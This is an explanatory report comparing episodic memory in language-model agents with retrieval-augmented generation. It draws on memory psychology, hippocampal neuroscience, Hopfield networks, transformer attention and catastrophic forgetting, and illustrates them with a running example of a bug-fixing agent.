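# Episodic Memory in AI Systems: Recalling Past Experience Compared with Retrieval-Augmented Generation

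## What episodic memory is, and where an AI system can keep information

Episodic memory is memory of particular past events, including what happened, when and where, who took part and how it turned out. Psychologists introduced the term to describe people. Engineers later borrowed it for software built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, because a language model by itself keeps nothing from one session to the next. A system with episodic memory keeps a record of its own past work and can look things up in it. In the usual form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system instead searches a collection of documents that people wrote.

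Suppose a company uses a language model to fix bugs in its billing program. Last month the program crashed whenever it renewed a yearly subscription that had begun on 29 February, because it looked for the same date in the next year, which had no 29 February. The model first moved the renewal to 1 March, but two tests failed because the accounting code requires a renewal to fall in the same month as the original purchase. The model then tried 28 February, the tests passed, and a developer accepted the change. Today a similar crash appears in the refund code. Without a record of last month's work, the system starts over and may well try 1 March again.

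Researchers call a system like this an agent. It is a model that works towards a goal in several steps, observing the result of each action before choosing the next. An agent's trajectory is the full record of what it observed and did in one task. In *EXPEREPAIR* (2025), which describes a real repair agent, a trajectory holds the fault report, the scripts that reproduce the fault, the candidate patches, and the test results before and after each patch. The agent's designers call its store of worked examples from past repairs episodic memory, and its separate store of general advice drawn from those repairs semantic memory. *AdaRepair-Mem* (2026), a later design, starts from the observations that repairs went better when the agent could draw on more past fixes from the same project, and that some projects have far fewer past fixes than others.

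### Four kinds of memory

An agent facing today's crash could use four kinds of memory. Episodic memory holds what it did about the renewals last month and which patch failed. Semantic memory holds facts that are true whether or not anyone recalls learning them, such as that 29 February exists only in leap years. Procedural memory is skill, such as knowing how to write a test that reproduces a crash before changing the code. Working memory holds what the agent needs for the next few minutes, such as the error message and the open file.

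The psychologist Endel Tulving separated episodic from semantic memory in a 1972 book chapter. In the chapter, episodic memory covers personal events and their relations in time and space, while semantic memory covers organised knowledge of words, concepts and rules. Fifteen years later, Tulving recalled that several speakers at a conference in Pittsburgh had used a new phrase, "semantic memory", in talks about how people understand language. He realised that psychologists since 1885 had been studying something else that had no name. Other researchers already used "event memory" in a different sense, so he adapted "nonepisodic", a word he had found in a book by S. Munsat.

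Semantic memory can include facts about oneself. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, contrasts remembering a trip to Paris with remembering that Paris is the capital of France, and also gives the example of remembering which city you were born in. That memory is semantic because you recall the fact without recalling an occasion. The same distinction applies to an agent's notes. "This team writes dates day-first" is semantic, even if the agent learned it on the job, while "On 4 September a reviewer rejected the patch because it wrote the date month-first" is episodic.

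Brain injury can impair episodic memory while sparing semantic memory. Tulving (2002), in *Episodic Memory*, describes K.C., who suffered a severe head injury in a motorcycle accident at thirty. K.C. knew that his parents owned a summer cottage and that he had spent a lot of time there. He could find it on a map and knew how long the drive took in weekend traffic, but he could not recall a single visit, or any other event of his life beyond the last minute or two. Cases this clear are rare, and many psychologists doubt that the two kinds of memory come from separate systems. Some think general information comes to mind more easily because people get more practice at retrieving it. Tulving himself, as Renoult and Rugg note in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction* (2020), held from 1972 onward that the two depend on each other. Software can have separate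 stores whether or not the brain does, so engineers don't need to settle this question.

### Three places to keep information

A system built on a language model can hold information in the model's weights, in its context window, or in a store outside the model.

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. What the model learns in training, such as the rule about leap years, is spread across these weights. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, and the model can use it without looking anything up. This knowledge is hard to change. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that writing new information into the weights takes a lot of computation and can overwrite or distort what the model learned earlier.

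The context window is the text the model can attend to at one time: its instructions, the conversation so far, and any files or passages that the surrounding software has added. If last month's trajectory were in the window, the agent could read it. But the window has a limit, and its contents are normally lost when the session ends. The intermediate results that the model computes as it reads, called its latent state, also usually disappear at the end of a request unless software saves them elsewhere, according to Huang and colleagues.

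An external store is anything outside the model that software can write to and read from, such as a text file, a database or a graph of linked entries. An episode store is an external store that holds the system's own past experience. Its contents outlast the session, and an engineer can add, correct or delete an entry without retraining the model. However, an entry has no effect until a search copies it into the context window. Searching takes time and can return the wrong entry.

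Most of these searches rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get lists that are close together. The software computes an embedding for every stored entry in advance. When the refund crash is reported, it computes one for the report, finds the stored entries with the closest embeddings, and pastes their text into the context window. "Renewal fails for customers who joined on 29 February" and "refund date error, leap-year account" share hardly any words, but their embeddings would probably be close.

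Working memory corresponds fairly well to the context window, but other kinds of memory can be kept in more than one place. A skill can be in the weights, as fluency in a programming language is, or in an external store as written steps, which is how some of the agents that Huang and colleagues survey keep their procedures. Facts can also be in either place. An episode starts in the context window during the task and is lost with that context unless software copies it elsewhere.

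### Five properties of an episodic memory for agents

Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define episodic memory more exactly for agents built on language models. They list five properties, three about how the memory operates and two about what it contains.

The first is long-term storage. Last month's repair has to remain available however much text the agent has processed since. The second is explicit reasoning, which means the agent can answer questions about a memory's content and reason from it. For example, if a developer asks why it avoids 1 March, it can cite the two failed tests. The third is learning from a single exposure. An agent may meet a given event only once, so it has to learn from that event without repetitions or variations.

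The content of an episodic memory must be instance-specific, describing a particular repair, for example, rather than repairs in general. It can include the reasoning that led to a decision at the time. The memory must also bind the event to its context, including when, where and why it happened. This context gives the agent more to recall and more ways to search. An agent could ask for everything it changed in the week before a release, even without knowing what kind of change it was looking for.

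Pink and colleagues compare the kinds of human memory on these five points:

| Kind of memory | Long-term storage | Explicit reasoning | Single exposure | Instance-specific | Bound context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Procedural | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Semantic | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Working | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Episodic memory differs from working memory in one column of the table and from semantic memory in three. By this standard, a context window that never filled up or closed would come close to being an episodic memory, but a store of bare facts would not, however long it lasted. The table's entries are coarse, though. People often learn a fact from hearing it once, which the "no" for semantic memory under single exposure seems to rule out. The theory that Pink and colleagues rely on explains this by proposing that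 a fast system first stores the occasion, and general knowledge then forms from it slowly.

*Position* argues for what builders should aim for, so its five properties are design targets rather than experimental findings. Pink and colleagues also graded existing techniques against the five properties, and none met them all. Methods that extend the context window fell short on long-term storage, plain RAG fell short on bound context, and methods that change the weights fell short on both single exposure and bound context. These grades date from 2025 and apply to families of methods, so a particular system can do better than its family.

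### Whether the word implies experience

The five properties leave out experience, which Tulving would consider the main feature of episodic memory. By 2002 he had moved well away from defining episodic memory by the kind of information it holds. He now thought it essentially combined a self, a sense of subjective time, and what he called autonoetic awareness, the awareness of re-experiencing an event from one's own past. He thought episodic memory was probably unique to humans. On that view, a billing agent with a perfect log of its work has no episodic memory and only has knowledge about its past, much as K.C. had knowledge about the cottage.

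Tulving's reason was partly a finding from memory tests that a person who correctly says a word was on a list may either remember seeing it there or just know that it was there. The correct answer does not reveal which kind of awareness the person had, so Tulving's criterion is very hard to apply to an animal that cannot describe its experience. Language models can describe remembering fluently, but they learned from text in which people describe remembering, so their descriptions are weak evidence of such awareness.

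Other researchers ask only whether an animal can retrieve what happened, where and when. Their best-known evidence comes from scrub jays, birds of the crow family that hide food and dig it up later. In *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, Clayton and Dickinson (1998) let jays hide peanuts in one side of a sand-filled tray and wax worms in the other, 120 hours apart, then returned the tray four hours after the second hiding. By then, worms hidden second were 4 hours old and still fresh, while worms hidden first were 124 hours old and rotten. Jays prefer fresh worms to peanuts, and one group had learned in earlier trials that worms rot. Before the test, the experimenters removed all the food and replaced the sand so that the jays could not rely on sight or smell.

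The analysis included the five birds in that group that hid both foods. Four of them went first to the worm side when the worms would have been fresh, and all five went first to the peanut side when the worms would have been rotten. With a second group, the experimenters had always replaced old worms with fresh ones. Those birds went first to the worm side on both tests, which is evidence against the idea that jays simply forget worms sooner than peanuts.

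The "when" matters most here. *Episodic memory in animals?* explains that knowing what is where proves little, since a rat can learn by association to press the left lever for water and the right one for food. Critics have also objected to the layout. With two places to search, a bird that avoids one ends up at the other whatever it remembers, and its memory of where the worms are might simply blur over time. *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke, 2025) therefore used four trays, two of which stayed covered until the search began. A bird with a blurred memory should search all four instead of switching to the nuts. Only four of the eleven jays completed both tests, so the pairwise comparison could not have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence for episodic-like memory in jays still comes mainly from the longer series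 of experiments that Clayton and her colleagues ran after 1998.

Clayton and Dickinson called the ability "episodic-like" because the birds' behaviour could not show what, if anything, they experienced when remembering. Davies and Clayton (2024), in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, set out three criteria for it. The animal must recall the what, where and when, hold them together as one memory, and be able to use that memory in ways that were not fixed when it was stored. Jays have met the third criterion by combining their memory of a hiding place with something they learned about the food only afterwards. Most studies of other species have concentrated on the first criterion.

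All three criteria apply to software. A log with a date and a file name on each line meets the first. A system that has split its record of last month's repair into separate facts, one about leap years and another about the accounting tests, may fail the second. To meet the third, an agent would have to use the record of the renewal crash to answer a question that nobody anticipated when the software stored the record, such as which parts of the program changed in September.

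DeChant considers both sides of the dispute and observes that researchers are building such memories into agents before it is settled. From here on, this report uses "episodic memory" in the functional sense, to mean a record of a particular past event, linked to its time, place, participants and outcome, that a system can retrieve and use later. This definition does not imply that the system experiences anything when it retrieves or uses the record.

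## How the hippocampus stores an event and recalls it from a cue

The hippocampus is a curved structure deep inside the temporal lobe on each side of the brain. It helps a person store an event after living through it once, and later recall much of that event from a small part of it, such as a name or a place. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) calls for AI retrieval systems that approximate what the hippocampus does. The first strong evidence of the hippocampus's role in human memory came from patients whose hippocampus had been surgically removed or damaged by injury.

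### What patients lost and what they kept

On 1 September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes of H.M., a young man whose epileptic seizures drugs could not control. The removal reached about 8 cm back from the tips of the lobes. H.M.'s seizures became less disabling, but he could no longer recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports that in April 1955 he gave the date as March 1953. Half an hour after eating lunch in front of Milner, he could not name any of the food and did not remember having eaten. He worked the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without getting faster.

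H.M.'s intelligence had not declined after the operation. He scored 112 on an IQ test, compared with 104 before, but only 67 on a memory scale. Like the other badly affected patients, he could remember a three-digit number for several minutes if nobody distracted him, but he forgot it as soon as his attention moved. He could therefore still hold information in working memory, but he retained almost none of it afterwards.

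Scoville and Milner compared H.M. with nine other patients, most of whom had had smaller operations for psychiatric illness. All eight people who had lost hippocampal tissue on both sides had some memory impairment. A woman who had lost only the tissue in front of the hippocampus scored 125 on the memory scale, and another patient who had lost the hippocampus on one side had no lasting impairment. This comparison made hippocampal damage the most likely cause, though the amount of tissue removed did not predict the severity of the impairment very well. One man with a 5.5 cm removal was as forgetful as H.M., while another with a 6 cm removal was only moderately impaired. In every patient with a damaged hippocampus, the surgeon had also removed neighbouring tissue, so Scoville and Milner could not rule out a contribution from the amygdala.

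The doubt about neighbouring tissue grew after H.M.'s death. Annese, Schenker-Ahmed and colleagues (2014), in *Postmortem examination of patient H.M.'s brain based on histological sectioning*, found that much of his hippocampus remained. But the entorhinal cortex, which supplies nearly all the input to one part of the hippocampus, was almost gone, so the remaining hippocampus may have received little input. Annese and colleagues also found white matter damage and a small lesion at the front of the brain. H.M.'s case is therefore good evidence that people need the hippocampal system to form new memories, but weaker evidence about the hippocampus alone.

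K.C., the man who knew all about his family's cottage but could not recall a visit, had even wider damage. Gao, Keith and colleagues (2020), in *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory*, examined his brain after he died at 62. They found severe loss of neurons in both hippocampi and damage to the thalamus and several areas of cortex. K.C. could still play chess and the piano. He could also learn some new facts, mostly through heavy repetition, but had trouble using them in unfamiliar situations. The damage was so widespread that nobody can say which lesion destroyed his memory for events. Gao and colleagues conclude, more safely, that the badly damaged regions are unlikely to be essential for the abilities he kept.

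H.M. and K.C. had learned most of what they knew before they were injured, but in 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues described three young people who had not. One had suffered brain injury at birth, one by the age of 4 and one at 9. All three had great difficulty remembering everyday events, yet they attended ordinary schools and learned to speak, read and answer factual questions at a low-average to average level. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, a review that questions how normal such learning is, gives their hippocampal volumes as 43% to 61% of the healthy average, with the surrounding cortex apparently unharmed. The review also cites an estimate that a hippocampus that has lost about 40% of its volume has lost nearly all its neurons.

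Tulving and Markowitsch (1998) welcomed the conclusion that people need the hippocampus to remember events but not to learn facts. *Semantic Processing Impairment in Patients with Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* describes the opposing view, that the hippocampus and the cortex around it support both. Its defenders point to people who struggled with facts as well as events after damage to these areas in adulthood. People injured as children might still learn facts because a child's brain can reorganise itself in a way that an adult's cannot. Vargha-Khadem, Gadian and Mishkin studied eleven patients and found the same split between events and facts whether the injury had come around birth or later in childhood. This counts against reorganisation in the first months of life as the explanation, but it doesn't settle whether children differ from adults.

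Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018), in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, call it a conundrum that these patients can draw general knowledge from events they can't remember. Recognition may partly explain this. According to *Episodic memory development*, these patients often do about as well as healthy people when they only have to pick out something they have seen before, and fail mainly when they have to recall it unaided. A child who finds a fact familiar each time it comes up in class might gradually learn it without remembering any of the lessons.

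### Keeping similar events apart

To recall one event, the brain has to distinguish it from similar ones. The billing agent's two crashes, one in renewals and one in refunds, are easy to confuse because they share a date, a programming language and much of their error message. If a brain stored two events this similar in mostly the same cells, a cue for one would also activate the other.

Information about an event enters the hippocampus through the entorhinal cortex. It passes through the dentate gyrus and then the regions CA3 and CA1, before returning to the entorhinal cortex and the rest of the cortex. Some connections skip stages. In the usual account, the dentate gyrus performs pattern separation, giving similar events distinct codes. It has a very large number of cells, and only a small share of them fire at once, which makes overlap between codes easier to avoid. For example, two random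 selections of 20 cells from 1,000 would share fewer than one cell on average, although the dentate gyrus does not select its cells at random.

Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, review two experiments in which the hippocampus represented overlapping experiences with different patterns of activity. In one, Chanales and colleagues had people learn routes that ran through the same places before splitting up. As people learned, their hippocampal activity for the shared stretches became less alike between routes, until it differed more than the activity for stretches that did not overlap. People whose activity diverged more were better at telling the routes apart. In the other experiment, researchers recorded from the hippocampus of food-caching birds and found a distinct pattern of activity for each of more than 100 caches. Caches that a bird had made at the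 same spot had different patterns, so the cells were not recording only the place. Each pattern came back when the bird retrieved the food.

Both results concern the hippocampus as a whole, so they don't prove that the dentate gyrus does the separating. Gershman and colleagues treat its role as one proposal among others. K.C.'s brain provides little evidence on this point, because part of his dentate gyrus unexpectedly survived and he still could not form or recover memories of events.

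### Recovering the whole from a part

Pattern completion is the recovery of a whole stored memory from part of it. Cells in CA3, a region of the hippocampus, have many connections with one another, and connections between cells that fire together grow stronger. When a cue reactivates some of the cells that were active during an event, those cells can excite the rest.

Nakazawa and colleagues (2002) tested this with mice that lacked NMDA receptors in CA3. Cells need these receptors to strengthen their connections in the usual way. The mice had to find a platform hidden just below the surface of a pool, using four landmarks around the room. With all four landmarks present, the altered mice learned and remembered the task as well as normal mice, so they had evidently stored the location. When the experimenters removed three landmarks, normal mice still searched in the right area, but the altered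 mice did much worse because they had trouble retrieving the location from the one that remained. The mice trained over many days, though, so the experiment tested completion rather than memory for a single event.

Different areas of the cortex represent the different kinds of parts that usually make up an event, such as a place, a person and a thing. Horner and colleagues (2015) had people imagine events made of these three parts, which they learned as overlapping pairs. Later, in a brain scanner, participants saw one part and had to recall another. The cortical area for the third part also became active, although they hadn't been asked to recall it. This happened more when participants had learned all the links within an event than when they had learned a chain with a link missing, and it correlated with activity in the hippocampus. People therefore seem to recall an event as a unit, although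 scanning can only establish that the cortical and hippocampal activity occur together.

### The hippocampus as an index

Hippocampal indexing theory, which Teyler and DiScenna proposed in 1986, predicts Horner's result. On their account, the sights, sounds and meanings that make up an event stay in the areas of cortex that processed them, and the hippocampus stores only an index entry recording which areas were active together. A cue activates part of the cortical pattern, the hippocampus matches that part to the entry, and the entry reactivates the rest. For example, the smell of a dish would lead to the entry for a dinner, which would bring back the table, the faces and the conversation.

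The theory explains why damage to either half of the system impairs episodic memory. In semantic dementia, a disease that destroys knowledge of concepts, people may still recognise things they encountered recently, but their memories lack much of their usual meaning, and Gershman and colleagues compare them to empty vessels. H.M. had nearly the reverse problem. His general knowledge was intact, but he could not make new entries that would lead back to it.

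Stronger evidence comes from experiments that switched the supposed entries on. Researchers call the cells that store a particular memory its engram. Liu and colleagues (2012) altered mice so that cells in the dentate gyrus that were active during a chosen period would later respond to light. During that period, the mice received foot shocks in one box. The experimenters then put them in a different box, where they had never been shocked, and shone light into the dentate gyrus through a thin fibre. The mice froze, a sign of fear, and stopped freezing when the light went off. Light did not have this effect on mice whose labelled cells had been active in a box without shocks. Reactivating a small group of cells was enough to bring back a learned fear. The experiment did not show whether the mice also recalled anything else about the first box.

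Indexing theory implies that cortical activity from an event should fail to return if the hippocampus is badly damaged. *When the brain, but not the person, remembers* reports that it does return in people with developmental amnesia. When patients saw a word they had earlier seen together with a scene, areas of cortex that respond to scenes became active again, although the patients were poor at saying whether there had been a scene. Perhaps their remaining hippocampal tissue was enough to reactivate the cortex. If not, the cortex has some other way of reviving its own activity, and the hippocampus adds something a person needs to use that activity.

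### Pattern completion as an equation

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a simple artificial network that performs pattern completion. Each memory is a list of numbers, all of them 1 or −1. Given a damaged list, the network keeps adjusting the numbers until they stop changing, ideally at the stored list most like the damaged one. The network can store only about 138 lists of 1,000 numbers, and at that limit it recalls them with small errors.

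Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, published a version that accepts any numbers and holds far more. Its rule for updating a cue is:

new state = X softmax(β Xᵀ cue)

X is a table with one stored pattern in each column. Xᵀ cue gives each pattern a matching score by multiplying the pattern and the cue number by number and adding up the products. β is a positive number that sets how strongly the best match dominates. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Multiplying by X then adds the patterns together in proportion to their weights.

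Suppose a network has stored three patterns of four numbers, β is 2, and the cue is (1, −1, 0, 0). The zeros stand for the part of the event that the cue leaves out.

| Stored pattern | Match with the cue | Match times β | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.018 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.965 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.018 |

The weighted sum of the patterns is about (1, −0.93, 0.96, −0.96). The rule has filled in the two missing numbers with values close to the second pattern's. Using this result as a new cue raises the second pattern's weight to 0.999, so a second step would remove nearly all the remaining error.

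Changing the cue to (1, 0, 0, 0) makes the network fail. All three patterns begin with 1, so each gets a third of the weight, and the result is (1, 0.33, 0.33, −0.33), an average that matches none of them. Further updates don't change it. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that the network also settles on a blend of similar patterns when the stored patterns are too alike. This is the mathematical reason for pattern separation. When random patterns are far enough apart, the number the network can store grows exponentially with the number of entries in each, and one update usually retrieves the right pattern almost exactly.

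The update rule is also, with small changes, the attention mechanism of the transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. For each piece of text in the context window, a transformer computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a list of numbers. It compares the query with all the keys, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and adds up the values in proportion:

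output = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the dimension of each key. The query corresponds to the cue, the keys to the stored patterns, and 1/√d to β.

The two operations are identical only in a special case, which *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) specifies as a single attention head (one copy of the mechanism) that does not transform its inputs first. Real transformers run many heads and transform the inputs with matrices learned in training. In the small example, d is 4, so β is 0.5, and the weight of the correct pattern drops from 0.965 to 0.58. A trained transformer can compensate by learning matrices that push the scores further apart.

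Attention also searches only the context window, so last month's repair stays out of its reach until other software copies the record in.

### Separate keys and values

Hopfield's network outputs the same stored pattern that the cue matches. Attention separates matching from output, using keys to find an item and values to hold its content. Gershman and colleagues think the brain makes the same division, with keys in the hippocampus and values in the cortex. They compare keys to the index at the back of a book, which helps a reader find a subject but contains almost nothing about it.

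Separating keys from values helps because finding and storing have different requirements. A good key differs as much as possible from other keys, while a good value is accurate. For the billing agent, the date and ticket number of a repair would make a good key because no other repair has both, but they are useless for writing a patch. Gershman and colleagues trained a tiny model to check that this difference between keys and values emerges from training. They started with random keys and values, each a pair of numbers, and adjusted them until the model returned the right answer for every key. The keys for different answers moved to opposite corners of the space, and the values moved to the correct answers.

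They also collect evidence that people forget mainly because they can't find a memory they still have. Berens and colleagues taught people where words belonged on a display and tested them after different delays. After longer delays, people could recall fewer locations, but the ones they did recall were as precise as before. In experiments by Shiffrin, people saw a series of word lists and had to recall the one before the most recent. Their recall depended on the length of that list, not on the length of the list after it. If new words had pushed out old ones, a longer final list would have made recall worse. People can also often tell that they know the answer to a trivia question before they can produce it, and this feeling predicts fairly well whether they will recognise the answer later. A system that matches a key before fetching the value would behave this way.

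The theory's boldest claim, that the brain stores memories indelibly, is hard to test. Although a memory that returns after years must have been stored all along, one that never returns could be either lost or inaccessible. Modelers also dispute the division between hippocampus and cortex. Whittington and colleagues' model, which reproduces how hippocampal cells respond to places, uses the same hippocampal activity as both key and value. It is also not known how neurons would learn the keys. Transformers learn theirs by sending error signals backwards through the whole network, and it is unclear whether brains do anything equivalent.

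The clearest difference between attention and animal memory is that recalling a memory can change it, while a value stays the same no matter how many times attention reads it.

### How recall changes and rebuilds memories

Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000) taught rats to fear a tone by following it with a shock. A day later they played the tone again and then injected the amygdala with a drug that stops cells from making new proteins. When the rats next heard the tone, they froze much less than untreated rats. The injection did not weaken the fear if the tone wasn't played first. Nader and his colleagues concluded that recalling a memory makes it unstable for a while, and that the brain has to store it again, a process called reconsolidation.

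It is less certain whether the drug erased the fear. Gershman and colleagues point to experiments in which animals seemed to lose a memory after receiving similar drugs but later recovered it, sometimes with time alone and sometimes after another dose of the same drug. In those cases the drug must have blocked access to the memory. Nader's rats had also learned only a link between a sound and a shock, which is much simpler than a memory of an episode.

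A year after the engram experiment with light, Ramirez and colleagues (2013) used the same method to give mice a false memory. They labelled the dentate cells that were active while mice explored a harmless box. The next day they put the mice in a second box and reactivated those cells with light while giving the mice shocks. Back in the first box, the mice froze, although they had never been shocked there. They did not freeze in a third box that they had never visited, so they had not become more fearful in general. The mice had linked the shock to their reactivated memory of the first box, even though it happened in the second. If everyday recall can also reactivate an old memory during a new event, the two could become mixed in the same way.

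Recall may go wrong in these ways because the brain reassembles an event from parts, and it seems to use much the same machinery to imagine events that never happened. Hassabis and colleagues (2007) asked five people with amnesia from hippocampal damage to invent ordinary scenes, such as lying on a sandy beach, rather than remember real ones. Four of the five gave much poorer descriptions than healthy people did, and they tended to describe separate fragments with no clear arrangement in space. K.C. could not imagine events in his own future either. Gao and colleagues report that he could still make sensible decisions about the future, so people can apparently weigh later consequences without picturing them.

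An episode store that keeps text word for word does not change when software reads it. Recall can still introduce errors if the system rewrites its records after each use, or if the model fills gaps in an incomplete record with plausible detail.

### Whether old memories stop needing the hippocampus

Scoville and Milner reported that H.M.'s early memories seemed vivid and intact, but that he had lost some memories from about the three years before his operation, including the death of a favourite uncle. This pattern led to the standard model of consolidation, in which the hippocampus ties together the parts of a new memory until the cortex has built lasting connections between them, after which the cortex can retrieve the memory alone. The related theory of complementary learning systems adds that the cortex learns slowly, partly from replayed experience, so that new events don't disrupt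 existing knowledge.

Nadel and Moscovitch, who proposed multiple trace theory in 1997, accepted the standard model's account for facts but rejected it for events. Steinvorth and colleagues (2005) summarise the theory as claiming that a person always needs the hippocampal system to retrieve an episode, however old. The standard model predicts that a patient with a destroyed hippocampus should remember a good deal of childhood, including particular events, whereas multiple trace theory predicts that the patient could keep facts about childhood but not detailed memories of single occasions.

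K.C. fits multiple trace theory because he lost his memory for events from his whole life, but his loss of facts was limited. He did worse with famous names and new words from the five years before his accident than with older ones. H.M. may fit it too. Steinvorth and colleagues questioned him in a way that separated events from facts and found that his memory for particular events was poor for every period of his life. The separation matters because a story about childhood usually mixes events with facts, such as where the family lived, and someone who has told it many times can tell it well from the facts alone.

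Supporters of the standard model reply that both men had damage outside the hippocampus. In K.C.'s case, this damage might have left him unable to picture scenes or search his memory properly. *Visual imagery deficits, impaired strategic retrieval, or memory loss* examines these two possibilities, and Gao and colleagues report that tests made both unlikely. But Bayley, Hopkins and Squire (2003) found that several amnesic patients with damage mostly confined to the temporal lobe's memory areas could describe events from their youth in about as much detail as healthy people. Different interviews, scoring methods and lesions probably explain some of the disagreement, but there are too few suitable patients to separate these causes.

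Animal experiments allow more control over the damage. Winocur and colleagues trained rats to expect a shock in one box. A day later, the rats froze in that box but not in a different one. After a week they froze in both, as if they remembered the shock but not where it had happened. Briefly returning them to the original box made them distinguish the two again, except for rats with hippocampal damage. Gershman and colleagues attribute the change to interference from other memories during the week, and think the reminder provided a cue specific enough to retrieve the right one. Another interpretation is that a general version of the memory no longer depended on the hippocampus, while the detailed version still did. Either way, the rats had kept the detail for at least a week and needed the hippocampus to retrieve it.

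## What learning in weights misses and stored episodes supply

Instead of keeping an episode store, the company with the billing agent could train the model further on the record of last month's repair, so that the weights held what the agent had learned and it didn't need to search. This often works badly. Training on new material can damage what a model already knows, and a model can absorb an event but still be unable to use it to answer questions unlike the ones it practised.

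### How new learning overwrites old learning

Training software compares a neural network's output for each example with the right answer, then changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. The same weights produce the answers to many inputs, so a change that improves one answer also alters others. When this destroys much of what the network had learned, researchers call it catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting.

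A network with three weights is enough to show the problem. It multiplies each number in the input by the matching weight and adds up the results. With weights (1, 0, 0), the input (1, 1, 0) gives 1, which is correct. Now the network has to learn that the input (0, 1, 1) should give −1, although it currently gives 0. One training step with a step size of 0.5 changes the weights to (1, −0.5, −0.5). The new answer is now right, but the old input gives 0.5 instead of 1. For a network this simple, the damage follows a rule:

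change in old answer = step size × error on new example × overlap of the two inputs

The overlap is the matching score from Hopfield's network, with the two inputs in place of the pattern and the cue. Here the overlap is 1, so the old answer changes by 0.5 × (−1) × 1 = −0.5. If the overlap were 0, the old answer would stay the same. Other weights, such as (1.33, −0.33, −0.67), produce both correct answers, and the network would reach them if training kept alternating between the two examples.

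In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen compared a neural network with people who learned two lists of word pairs. Both lists had the same first words but paired them with different second words, so "locomotive" might go with "dishtowel" in one list and "banana" in the other. People forget the old list gradually, and still recall more than half of it after learning the new one as well as they can. The network lost almost the whole old list before it got a single new pair right. *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks* reports the same problem in a simulated network whose cells signal in brief spikes, as neurons do. After the network learned a second task, its score on an earlier one fell to 0.52, no better than guessing. Mixing the two tasks during training let it learn the new one without losing the old.

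Giving every input its own weights would prevent interference, but the network would generalise poorly. A network trained on robins and canaries can learn that a sparrow is a bird and correctly predict that it flies, because the three birds share weights. Shared weights can also cause a network to apply an exception too widely. In one simulation, researchers repeatedly trained a network on the facts that penguins swim and cannot fly, without reviewing anything else, and it began to predict the same of other animals. When the researchers mixed the penguin facts with the earlier training material, the network learned the new facts much more slowly but with very little damage to its other knowledge.

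### A fast learner and a slow one

People keep learning without losing most of what they knew. In 1995, James McClelland and his colleagues explained this with the theory of complementary learning systems. In this theory, the cortex slowly learns what many experiences have in common, while the hippocampus quickly stores single events. The hippocampus later replays those events to the cortex, mixed with other experiences, which protects what the cortex has already learned.

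Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, give two reasons why the cortex has to learn slowly. Each experience is only one sample of the world, and small changes let the cortex average over many. The best value for each connection also depends on all the other connections, so early corrections are weak and unreliable. But an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole needs to learn from that one encounter to avoid the place. If its cortex made large changes to store the event, they could distort what the animal knew about less dangerous animals. A hippocampus alone would not be enough either, because its capacity is limited and its separate codes for each event ignore what similar events share.

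The theory depends on replay, and the first strong evidence for replay came from sleeping rats. In *Reactivation of hippocampal ensemble memories during sleep* (1994), Wilson and McNaughton recorded from many hippocampal place cells at once in three rats. A place cell fires when the rat is at a particular location. Cells that had fired together while the rats moved around were more likely to fire together in the sleep that followed than in the sleep before. Cells that had been silent, or had fired at different locations, did not show this increase, so the effect was not a general rise in cells firing together during sleep. It faded during each sleep session.

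Louie and Wilson (2001), in *Temporally structured replay of awake hippocampal ensemble activity*, found that hippocampal activity in rats during REM sleep, the stage in which people dream, reproduced patterns from tens of seconds to minutes of waking behaviour at about the original speed. These sequences are evidence that the brain repeats an experience in order, which cells firing together do not prove. Replay is much faster in rest and deeper sleep. Kumaran and colleagues describe short bursts of hippocampal activity, called sharp-wave ripples, in which cells repeat an experience about 20 times faster than it happened, so one event can recur many times in a single sleep.

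Other experiments tested whether replay has any effect. Disrupting ripples in rats impaired consolidation. Blocking the output of CA3 in mice after they had learned to fear a place reduced ripples and also impaired consolidation. These results make ripples a likely cause of consolidation, but they don't establish that the cortex learns from a mixture of old and new events. Kumaran and colleagues leave open which old memories would go into the mixture. They also consider whether the cortex might supply patterns from its own general knowledge, so that the hippocampus would have to replay only recent events.

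Replay can also depart from what an animal experienced. Rats' hippocampal cells can trace shortcuts the animals never took and places they have seen but not visited, and paths that lead to rewards are replayed more often. Kumaran and colleagues think this selectivity helps an animal learn from rare but important events. For example, a child who knows many friendly dogs and then meets an aggressive one should update their general knowledge of dogs, and extra replay of the frightening encounter would keep the many ordinary ones from outweighing it. The same process might go wrong in post-traumatic stress disorder, if one terrible event replays so often that it dominates.

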